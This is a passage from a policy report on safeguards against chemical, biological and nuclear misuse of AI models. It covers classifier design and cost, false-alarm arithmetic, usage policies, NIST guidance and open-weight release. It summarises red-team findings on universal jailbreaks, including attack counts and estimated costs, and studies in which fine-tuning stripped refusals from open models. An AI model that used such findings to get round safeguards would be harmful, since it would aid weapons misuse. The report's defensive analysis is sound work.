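The system that people attacked for thousands of hours was therefore not the one with the low refusal rate. Wider coverage also increased wrong refusals, to about 1.74% of ordinary traffic in an improved version with rules for all CBRN weapons. Even in the chemical version, the increase in refusals was more noticeable for people asking about chemistry.

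In the same study, a model without safeguards gave harmful answers 16% of the time on a sample of the human testers' prompts. Refusal training reduced this only to 14%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The starting figure was low, probably because the testers had often changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. The sample may therefore understate how well refusal training works against cruder attacks.

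### Cheaper classifiers

In later versions, Cunningham and colleagues tried to reduce the compute required without losing protection. They first replaced the input classifier with an "exchange" classifier, which scores each answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless when read alone. This worked better but used 50% more compute. They then added a lighter classifier in front, which passed only about 10% of traffic to the exchange classifier. In the final version, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier. For those conversations, the system averages the two scores.

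The table compares the systems. A serious weakness is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.71 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.85 | 0.038% |
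| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.78 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.05 | 0.050% |

The newest classifiers add less than 1% to the cost of running a model, down from about 24% for the 2025 version. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason for a large company to go without them.

The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. The final figure comes from a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found between three and four on average, but by chance they would have found one or none about one time in nine. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

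The probe seems to help because its mistakes differ from those of a separate classifier. Two separate classifiers tend to miss the same attacks, so adding a second helps less. But the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers. Even when the average refusal rate is 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, the rate for biologists can be much higher.

OpenAI has also used two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage checks for a subject, such as biology, instead of signs of a jailbreak. This test is simpler, although it sends a biologist's ordinary questions to the second stage too.

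### The nuclear classifier

A private company may not know which nuclear questions are dangerous, because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret. Anthropic therefore developed a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of warning signs that separate weapons development from nuclear energy, medicine and policy, written to avoid revealing classified details.

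Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on invented conversations so that the agency would not have to see users' real ones. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

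Those percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have a more than 40% chance of raising no false alarms in 80. The test therefore shows that the classifier detects most of the warning signs on the agency's list, but gives little evidence of how often it would wrongly flag innocent users.

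When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic in 2025, it produced false alarms, flagging people who were discussing news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

### Looking for ten conversations in 100 million

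False alarms matter because they can far outnumber correct detections. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 10 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would flag 9 or 10 malicious conversations (0.95 × 10 = 9.5) and about 100,000 harmless ones (0.001 × 99,999,990), so only about one flagged conversation in 10,500 would be malicious.

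Catching every malicious conversation would hardly change this ratio, because it would add only half a conversation, on average, to the number caught. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, but reviewers would still have to check about 1,050 conversations for each malicious one.

How much false flags matter depends on what the operator does with them. A company may accept 100,000 unnecessary refusals, since each is only a nuisance, but it could hardly ban 100,000 customers or report them to the police. Having staff review 100,000 flagged conversations for ten minutes each would take almost 17,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for eight people.

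A second automated stage makes human review manageable. Suppose it keeps 95% of the malicious conversations it receives and clears 99% of the harmless ones. About 1,000 harmless conversations and nine malicious ones would remain, and one person could check them in just over four weeks. However, the two stages together would catch about 90% of malicious conversations, down from 95% with the first stage alone.

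A second stage helps only if it has better information or judgement than the first. If it makes the same mistakes, most of the harmless conversations flagged by the first stage will still reach the staff. Anthropic's summaries helped because they put several conversations side by side. An account's history can also help, since a question that looks alarming by itself may be ordinary for someone who has spent months on vaccine research.

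Operators also cannot measure their success well. They can check flagged conversations and count the false alarms, but they don't know how many malicious conversations the classifier missed. Red-teaming provides some evidence about that.

### Recent independent tests

By December 2025, government testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the effort required had risen sharply. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the biological safeguards of one leading model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

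Safeguards were much weaker on some companies' models, and usually weaker outside biology. More capable models were not reliably safer. In one comparison, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them, which supports expecting more from companies whose safeguards are weak.

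In mid-2026, the research organisation FAR.AI found a similar gap when it tried 1,500 prepared attacks on the leading models of four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It counted an attack as universal if it got usable answers to at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields (chemical, biological, explosives, cyber, or radiological and nuclear). No attack met this standard against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 1,000 attacks that software assembled at random, 63 met it against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 that an expert chose, 385 met it against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

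In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated that an attacker with its tools could find a universal jailbreak by random search for about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. The estimate for the other two models was at least $14,000. Even the strongest safeguards on one model therefore do little for public safety while an equally useful model has weak ones.

The test may understate or overstate the risk. It left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be particularly effective against well-defended models, so the two models that resisted the tested attacks may still be vulnerable. Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the answers were scientifically correct, so a successful attack does not prove real uplift. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

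Results from testing chatbots may not apply to agents that use scientific software. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent, and many failed to recognise disguised threats. Agents that could reason about the biological details of a request sometimes detected dangers that simpler filters missed. So a classifier that works well on conversations may need to be combined with a system that can reason about the biology.

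### GovAI's proposal for a common standard

The evidence on safeguards is hard to compare because each tester chooses its own questions and definition of success. SecureBio argues that the Fable 5 episode showed there is no established process for deciding whether a model's protections are good enough, and it wants independent evaluators to have better access to models. In June 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* made seven recommendations for such a process.

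Companies would report results on shared tests, broken down by type of biological risk. They would also report the share of harmless requests their safeguards block, because a company could otherwise get an excellent score by refusing all biology. BioTIER, a test of biological refusals, checks both whether a model answers harmful requests and whether it refuses harmless ones. Companies would also report how easily testers got past the safeguards and how capable the model was afterwards, since some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

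GovAI's most important recommendation for runtime controls is that companies should judge safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model. The same model may have strict classifiers in a public chatbot, looser ones for vetted scientists, and a different set on a cloud platform, so it may be safe on one service but not on another. Timm and colleagues tested each model through its developer's own programming interface, so their results do not show how well the same model is protected elsewhere. Protection can differ greatly even within one company, as it did when Anthropic's contractor conversations ran without the bioweapon classifiers.

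GovAI also wants requirements to become stricter as a model's biological uplift grows, even if the model has not reached the next capability threshold. Currently, a company can apply one set of protections to every model between two thresholds, although the most capable may be much more dangerous than the least capable. When someone finds a new weakness, the company would have to report how it reassessed its safeguards. The last two recommendations concern trusted access for researchers, with extra oversight to make up for looser restrictions.

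The proposal is less developed on the later layers. GovAI acknowledges that most current tests do not cover access controls or monitoring after release. It also only outlines how to combine all the layers into a "safeguard level" for different kinds of attacker. This is a serious gap, since a service with mediocre classifiers and excellent investigators might be safer than one with excellent classifiers and mediocre investigators. Testing the investigators is also harder, because outsiders would have to imitate a suspicious customer for weeks without the company's staff knowing.

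### Splitting up requests

The Frontier Model Forum warns that an attacker can divide a project into questions that look harmless on their own, or spread them across several accounts. Filters that score one exchange at a time are weak against these tactics.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a long project also gives safeguards more chances to interrupt it. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only part of one. The chance of getting every answer in full over ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But this assumes the steps are independent. If one jailbreak works on every question, the later steps add no protection, which is why testers concentrate on these universal jailbreaks. And a trained scientist may need help with only one or two steps.

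Account monitoring is the better defence against split requests, because it can connect questions that a classifier scores separately. *BioSecBench-Refusal* notes that harm from an AI agent is unlikely to come from a single prompt. Monitoring still fails when an attacker uses several companies' models and no company sees enough to be suspicious. Companies could share warnings about dangerous users, but that would mean exchanging information about customers who may have done nothing wrong.

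### The cost to privacy

An operator has to store and search conversations to connect requests over time. Many of the people it watches most closely will be scientists with unpublished results or commercial secrets, and some business customers insist on contracts that bar the provider from storing anything. The Frontier Model Forum considers it difficult to define abusive behaviour without violating privacy or flagging legitimate research.

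Reviewing conversations in stages reduces the intrusion as well as the workload. In the invented example, staff would read about 1,000 conversations instead of 100,000. An operator can also delete unflagged conversations quickly, although that makes it harder to spot a project that someone spreads over several months. Keeping records for a limited period seems justified for a service that can explain dangerous biology in detail, but it is much harder to justify for a tool that summarises invoices.

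### Who runs each layer on a cloud platform

Runtime controls protect only the copies of a model that an operator controls. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that monitoring, output screening and revoking access all depend on that control, so none of them can be enforced on downloaded copies.

Several companies may share control even while the weights remain secret, as the developer, the cloud company and the software firm do in the opening case. Contracts differ, but the table shows who can usually operate each layer when the model runs on the cloud company's servers.

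| Layer | Who can run it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer, before it supplies the model | It cannot check who the user is |
| Probes | The cloud company, using probes from the developer | The developer has to make new ones for each model |
| Input and output classifiers | The cloud company; the software firm can add its own | The firm may lack weapons expertise |
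| Account monitoring | The software firm for its users; the cloud company for the firm's account | The cloud company may see all the firm's users as one customer |
| Human review | Any company that stores the conversations and has permission to read them | Reviewers may need the developer's or a government's help |
| Bans | The software firm for a user; the cloud company for the whole firm | The user can go to another service |
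| Reports to authorities | Any company that discovers the misuse | Only the software firm may know the user's name |

The developer may have the best classifiers and investigators but never see the conversation. As a condition of supplying the model, it can require the cloud company to run the developer's classifiers, and the two can agree in advance who investigates an alert. The cloud company needs the software firm's help to monitor accounts. If the firm assigns each user a permanent random code and attaches it to their requests, the cloud company can link each user's requests without learning their name. It can also ask the firm to suspend one user without cutting off every laboratory that uses the product.

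## The case for usage policies and duties on deployers

Advocates of usage policies and deployers' duties start with the rules for using a model, because a model does no harm until someone uses it, and the deployer decides what it should be used for. The deployer also knows its customers and can remove anything the product doesn't need for its purpose.

A developer's general-purpose model has to serve vaccine researchers, novelists and curious teenagers, so every refusal may turn away someone with a good reason to ask. A deployer can avoid this problem by narrowing its product. For example, a firm that sells invoice-processing software can block all questions about pathogens without losing business.

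Fewer, better-known customers also make monitoring easier. Suppose 2,000 named laboratory staff hold 200,000 conversations a month with the software firm's assistant, and its classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the rate in the earlier invented example. The firm's staff could check those 200 false alarms in about 33 hours, at ten minutes each. If biologists set off ten times as many, the work would occupy about two people full-time. The firm could also look up what each laboratory works on, which the developer usually can't.

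### What a written rule adds

A company that cuts off a paying customer without a rule that allows it risks a contract dispute. A very general rule may be enough to avoid one. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) reserve the right to withhold access where the company reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or anyone else. With a specific ban, customers also know the limits in advance, and a suspended user has something definite to appeal against.

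Written rules can also make clear that a refusal is not an accusation. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a blocked answer does not in itself indicate a violation. This matters to scientists because classifiers block many innocent requests.

The same rules can obstruct people who test safeguards. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic bans jailbreaking without its permission. NIST suggests that developers consider waiving their terms of service and legal liability for red teams, but such waivers would help only the testers a company has chosen to work with.

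### The CBRN clauses of three developers

Anthropic has the most detailed ban. It covers designing, making, acquiring, testing or planning to use CBRN weapons, and extends to precursors, delivery mechanisms and critical technology such as nuclear enrichment. A separate clause bans modifying biological or chemical agents to "adjust or optimize" properties such as lethality. The clause makes no exception for purpose, so read literally, it would cover a vaccine researcher who weakens a virus. Anthropic lets life scientists apply for looser safeguards, but the policy does not say that acceptance lifts the ban.

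The current text of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, and they are based partly on misuse for weapons development that the company saw over the past year.

OpenAI's current usage policy, which dates from November 20, has a one-line ban on "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE", where the E stands for explosives. The company can agree in writing to exempt particular partners from some of its rules.

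Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not name CBRN weapons. It bans helping with terrorism, violence or illegal activity, for example by providing instructions for making or obtaining illegal or regulated substances. Google may make exceptions for scientific or educational reasons.

Making these weapons is a crime almost everywhere, so Google's general ban probably covers most of what Anthropic spells out. The detail is most useful to a deployer that has to decide whether a customer's unusual project is allowed. There is no evidence that a longer clause prevents more misuse.

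The penalties differ more in practice. Anthropic may warn users or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes revoking access when the company detects someone trying to plan or carry out violence. A help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* warns that Google may restrict a user's AI products or entire Google account after repeated violations. Losing an email account is a heavy penalty, but waiting for repeated violations makes more sense for spam than for weapons, where one serious attempt to get help should be enough to restrict a user.

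### Licences for open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights sets its rules in a licence, and many licences don't mention weapons. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, is one of the stricter ones. It includes a policy that bans uses related to "nuclear industries or applications" and to materials covered by US laws on biological and chemical weapons. The nuclear wording is broad enough to cover civilian power stations.

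OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the software for. In a short accompanying policy, the company asks users to obey the law.

Chinese developers have also released models both with and without use restrictions. DeepSeek's December 2024 licence for its V3 model banned military and unlawful uses without naming CBRN weapons, and required anyone who passed the model on to include the same restrictions. A month later the company released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in April 2025 under Apache 2.0, which has none either. A deployer therefore has to read the licence for the exact version it uses, and will often have to write its own ban on weapons work.

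Even a strict licence is hard to enforce. Shahi and Conner (2024), of the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, told NIST it was unclear how Meta's policy would work in practice. Meta could act against a company that openly broke the terms, but it may never learn what an anonymous downloader does.

### How a rule reaches the user

Suppose the laboratory assistant in the opening case runs on Claude. Anthropic's policy covers the software firm and its users, whether the firm buys from Anthropic or through the cloud company. But the researcher has an agreement only with the firm and may never have seen Anthropic's rules, so the firm needs to repeat the ban in its own terms.

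Developers can require deployers to prevent misuse by their users. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* apply Google's prohibited-use policy to customers of its Co-Scientist research agent. They also forbid the customer to "allow End Users to" use the agent for academic dishonesty. Developers could use the same wording to forbid customers to let end users work on weapons.

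Each company enforces the rules mainly against its own customer. The developer can cut off a firm that buys from it directly, or hold the cloud company to the terms on which it supplied the model. The researcher's colleagues can't enforce anything, but they may be the first to notice something wrong.

Developers do little of this checking before a product launches. OpenAI requires approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, but not for applications built on them. It used to require approval for applications too, until October 2022, and registration until that November. It then relied on automated and manual monitoring instead, although its models have since become far more capable.

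Identity checks leave a similar gap. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported in mid-2026 that Anthropic's new identity-check policy did not apply to business customers, including those who build products on Claude. So in the opening case, the software firm may be the only company able to verify the researcher's identity.

### NIST's suggested actions for CBRN risk

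NIST's Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1, labels 31 of its suggested actions CBRN. NIST says that not every action suits every organisation and leaves each organisation to decide which apply. The table combines closely related actions and assigns them to parties according to what each one controls.

| Suggested action | Party it suits best |
|---|---|
| Write a test plan and response policy before developing a highly capable model | Developer |
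| Set rules for collecting data, check training data for CBRN information and remove it where appropriate | Developer, and anyone who retrains the model |
| Set policies for testing capabilities and safeguards before and after release | Developer |
| Commission independent evaluations in proportion to the risk | Developer, with outside evaluators |
| Try new ways of measuring risk and use purpose-built test environments | Developer and outside evaluators |
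| Involve national security professionals | Developer, with government |
| Plan and run red-teaming and similar exercises, choose suitable participants and judge the results | Developer; deployer of a specialist product |
| Measure risk in the setting where people will use the product | Deployer, with the developer's help |
| Model possible threats | Both |
| Define levels of risk and reconsider how much to tolerate | Both |
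| Set minimum standards for approving a release | Both, each for its own release |
| Plan how to halt development or deployment | Both |
| Consult communities about unacceptable uses | Both |
| Publish an acceptable use policy | Both |
| Record foreseeable illegal uses | Deployer |
| Reassess the model when it enters a new field, and set up warnings for unexpected uses | Deployer or downstream developer |
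| Compare outputs with the organisation's limits and check them for CBRN content | Whoever can see the outputs |
| Verify that the system handles weapons requests properly, and test for ways round its safeguards | Both |
| Monitor the system after release | Whoever can see the traffic |
| Retrain or retire a model that performs outside set limits | Developer to retrain; deployer to retire |
| Protect whistleblowers | Every organisation |

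A software firm can do little about the first six rows, which require access to the training process or rare expertise. It can contribute most in the lower rows, where the work depends on knowing what the product is for and noticing when someone uses it for something else.

A deployer of a laboratory assistant would miss much of the relevant advice by searching the document only for the CBRN label. NIST does not attach the label to its suggestions on terms of service, content filters or reading a supplier's system card. It also omits the label from its advice to reassess a model after connecting it to a new source of documents, and to ask suppliers to give notice of serious incidents.

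### Three deployers with different duties

The same model can call for very different precautions in different products. The table suggests what three deployers should do.

| Product | Restrict | Log | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital chatbot | Subjects outside the hospital's services, including how to make or obtain toxic agents | Blocked requests and attempts to get round the limits, with the same protection as patient records | Safeguard failures to the developer; threats to hospital security |
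| General assistant | Dangerous subjects, using the developer's classifiers; scientific tools for users it has not checked | Account histories, for a limited period | Suspected weapons work to the developer; serious threats to the police |
| Laboratory agent that can order materials | Access to named staff at institutions it has checked; purchases to an approved list | Every order and equipment command, with the user, the approver and the model version | Suspicious orders to the institution's safety officer, the supplier and the developer |

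The hospital can remove most of the risk by limiting what its chatbot will answer. An emergency doctor may need to know how to treat exposure to a nerve agent, but nobody needs a hospital chatbot to explain how to make the agent. Most of the hospital's other duties concern patients. For example, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a diagnosis or treatment recommendation before a patient receives it.

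A general assistant has no narrow purpose that would limit its use, so its deployer depends heavily on the developer's safeguards. The deployer can add to these by monitoring each account over time.

The laboratory agent needs the strictest controls because it can act as well as answer questions. When a model controls hardware that mixes or dispenses hazardous materials without human approval, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it. The equipment must also stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services, and something other than the model must enforce the equipment's operating limits. These rules don't apply to enclosed instruments that handle only harmless materials.

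Anthropic's policy does not include buying materials in its list of high-risk physical actions. It makes whoever builds or deploys an agent responsible for what the agent does through its tools, but does not specifically require a person to approve an order. For anything hazardous, the deployer should require approval from someone other than the person who requested the order, so that a malicious scientist cannot approve their own purchase.

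### The dispute over the scope of NIST's guidance

NIST's first draft of AI 800-1, published in July 2024, focused on initial developers and set other parties aside. Shahi and Conner objected that downstream developers and deployers are primary actors in the use of these models and should be fully within the draft's scope. They wanted NIST to add recommendations on third parties to each of the draft's seven objectives, where appropriate.

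*Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level* (2024), an earlier report from the same institute, argued that weak oversight let developers pass the job of protecting users on to deployers. Shahi and Conner therefore wanted developers to impose safety requirements on deployers, enforce them, and refuse access to any deployment they could not monitor. They also asked developers to publish statistics on the action they take against deployers and users.

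Shahi and Conner gave the example of Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, which ran on OpenAI's technology. ChatGPT users could report a bad answer directly to OpenAI, but My AI users could report one only to Snapchat. A deployer that has broken the developer's rules has no incentive to pass such a complaint on. They proposed that users be able to report to both companies.

The Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society, two non-profits that study technology's effects on society, warned in joint comments that a developer's tests may not predict the risks of a finished product, partly because the tests may measure something irrelevant to that product. For example, a model's tendency to flatter users might be a sensible general measure of manipulation, but it is of little use for assessing an application that sets reminders. Deployers also adapt models in ways that can undo the safeguards,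 sometimes by accident.

The two organisations asked NIST to have developers tell deployers how uncertain their test results are and how fragile the safeguards become after changes. For CBRN risk, a developer would tell the software firm, for example, that it had tested the model only as a chatbot and not as an agent with a purchasing account.

NIST kept its emphasis on initial developers in the second draft because these developers know the most about a model and can reduce its risks before anyone builds on it. The draft acknowledges that developers may share responsibility with others, and that a deployer's choice of setting and safeguards affects the risk. Shahi and Conner had wanted every objective to cover these other parties, but the draft gives them a separate section instead.

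NIST's reasoning is sound for work that only a developer can do, such as filtering training data or testing a model without its safeguards. It is weaker for an AI agent used in laboratory work, where much of the danger comes from tools that the deployer adds later. NIST could keep its focus on developers for most products and set specific duties for deployers that connect a model to laboratory equipment or suppliers.

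### Attackers who ignore the rules

Supporters of usage policies can accept that a contract clause will not deter someone planning mass murder, because the rules also bind the companies between the developer and the attacker. A software firm that could lose access to the model has good reason to check its customers and investigate alerts.

This reply depends on detection, which runtime controls provide. If a firm identifies and bans six of ten malicious users before they get useful help, and three of those six find an equally helpful model elsewhere, the firm has stopped three of the ten. Without monitoring, even a firm with a well-written policy would have stopped none of them.

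Small deployers' lack of expertise is a more serious difficulty. A firm with five employees can confirm that a laboratory exists, or limit purchases to an approved list, without any knowledge of weapons, but it may have nobody with the expertise to judge whether a strange question about a virus is dangerous. The firm should be able to send such cases to the developer, and the two should agree in advance whom to contact and how quickly they will respond. NIST recommends that incident response plans include contact details and a format for notifications.

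An attacker could also pose as a deployer. Shahi and Conner suggested that access through third parties was perhaps the easiest route to misuse. An attacker who sets up a company and opens a business account could become the only person responsible for checking the company's users. The developer or cloud company might still catch the attacker by monitoring accounts, but neither would have a trustworthy deployer to ask about suspicious activity.

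Developers could make misuse harder by running pre-launch checks on products that can order or handle hazardous materials. Reviewing every application would be slow, but far fewer have these capabilities. OpenAI already requires approval for services that resell direct access to its models, and it could extend that requirement to laboratory agents with purchasing accounts.

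## Who can act once weights are released or a model is modified

A developer can require approval for laboratory agents only while it controls access to its model. As Hadley (2026) notes in *Guardrails Under Test*, a company that keeps its weights private can update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it and for what. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for downloaded copies.

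The developer cannot keep the model's refusals in place either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, researchers found that an expert with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours could cut the refusals of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 from 100% to 5% on standard tests while keeping nearly all the model's abilities.

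People disagree about who should be responsible. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, focuses mainly on the decision to release, and argues that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) opposes restricting release and would share responsibility more widely, through measures such as records of training runs, new tests after each modification, and legal liability for companies that deploy altered models.

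### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of danger, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the published version refused harmful requests, but that is little guide to what an attacker could do after altering the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore modified gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. They trained one version to stop refusing and another to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser. They also ran a similar test for hacking. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning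 expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million but could not build such a model from scratch.

Retraining gpt-oss cut its refusals to almost nothing, with little effect on its other abilities. The version retrained for biology scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's own tests and lower on the others. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, and its safety advisers concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was too.

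The retrained model generally performed slightly better than the other open models. On SecureBio's tests, it averaged about three to five points more than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so the real lead was probably smaller.

This test is much more informative than counting refusals, but it may have missed some of what an attacker could do. It used a fairly small training dataset and simple software tools, and it did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can also combine it with any tool or dataset that has appeared since.

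### Reflection AI's test of Beam

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is the most detailed recent assessment of an open model. Reflection AI compared Beam, which has about 501 billion parameters, with 12 other open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3, on biology tests by SecureBio.

| Test | Beam | Best open model | Expert reference score | Beam's rank of 13 |
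|---|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33% | 8 |
| Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14% | 8 |
| Virology laboratory methods | 52% | 56.4% | 21.1% | Tied for 3 |
| Work with human pathogens | 61% | 61% | 31% | 1 |

Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which means no material change compared with similar open models. The scores support that rating, since even where Beam came first, four other models were within a point of it. But all 13 models beat the expert reference score on the pathogen test, where the lowest model score was 48.3%. A small difference between models is therefore not evidence of whether their shared level of ability is dangerous.

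The company also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points.

The trial had no comparison group working without a model, so it cannot establish Reflection AI's conclusion that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives novices material help. It is weak evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3. For chemical weapons, the company reported one multiple-choice test of its own, on which Beam scored 62.4% and the other models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. It also referred to outside assessments.

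Beam's biology and chemistry results cover the model only as published, with no equivalent of OpenAI's retraining test. The model refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, the second-best result, while ten of the 13 models refused 35.9% or less. For an open model, these figures apply only to people who use it unaltered.

### How far behind open models are

Safeguards on closed models can delay an attacker only until open models reach the same capability. CAISI, the NIST centre since renamed CAISSI, tested DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading US models (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its tests in advance and included some that DeepSeek could not have seen. Both open and closed models have advanced since then.

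The eight-month estimate covers hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics, not CBRN weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that some Claude models could meaningfully help someone make a known weapon. If open models were also eight months behind in biology, one would match those Claude models by about May 2027. It would have no classifiers unless whoever ran it added them.

Public testing for CBRN risk is patchy. When Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available in July 2026, British and American government testers examined it before the weights were published. However, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. In mid-2025, CFG found that Meta had released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, and that the French company Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but no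 further capability testing.

CFG also contrasted two releases from that spring. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because of CBRN risk, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but no common standard required anyone to check whether it was.

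### Evo 2 and other biological design models

The problem extends beyond chatbots to specialised biological models, which are smaller and easier to retrain. Developers usually publish the weights of these models. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, is fully open. Its developers tried to limit misuse by leaving out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. At first, Evo 2 was poor at predicting how mutations affect these viruses.

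Data filtering is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open model, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data withstood a good deal of retraining, but the results for biological models are less encouraging.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, retrained a version of Evo 2 on some of the kinds of virus that had been filtered out of its training data. In less than an hour on one specialised chip, it learned to model the sequences of closely related species that the researchers had held back. It improved much less, or not at all, on more distant relatives. After about 29 hours of retraining, its predictions of the effects of mutations had a correlation of 0.164 with laboratory measurements,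 up from 0.034. That is still weak, but close to what the researchers found for a protein model trained without such a filter. They also found that Evo 2 already contained some relevant information before any retraining.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) likewise improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by training it on genomes excluded from its original training data. Neither study could measure how much that filtering had limited the model's abilities, because no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison.

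Maiwald and colleagues trained matched pairs of protein models, with and without viral data. Removing the viral data worsened viral predictions more in larger models, but left other predictions almost unchanged. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the average correlation on 31 viral tests fell by 0.124, mostly because of one family of viruses. Restoring the lost performance cost more for larger models, but only $47 to $79 in computing even for the largest.

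All these results are about predictions made on a computer. Nobody used the models to make a virus, and better predictions would not remove the need for a laboratory. The results also depend on the attacker having suitable data and knowing how to retrain a model. Righetti and colleagues conclude that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them, and coding agents may soon supply the retraining skills that some attackers lack.

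Once a model's weights are released, the main thing left to control is the data people could use to modify it. Even if the developer left viral genomes out of the training data, others can still get them from public databases. Restricting data that is already public would achieve little. Scientists, funders and databases have more influence over how new measurements of dangerous viruses are shared, and those measurements could make a future model much more useful to an attacker.

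### The argument for release

Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders make models safer. Reflection AI's *Frontier Open Intelligence* says independent researchers can find risks and hold developers to account in ways that closed development prevents. Much of the research in this report, including the work on whether filtering survives retraining, depended on access to weights. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that open models make the public more aware of what AI can do and help people outside AI companies study how to keep AI under control.

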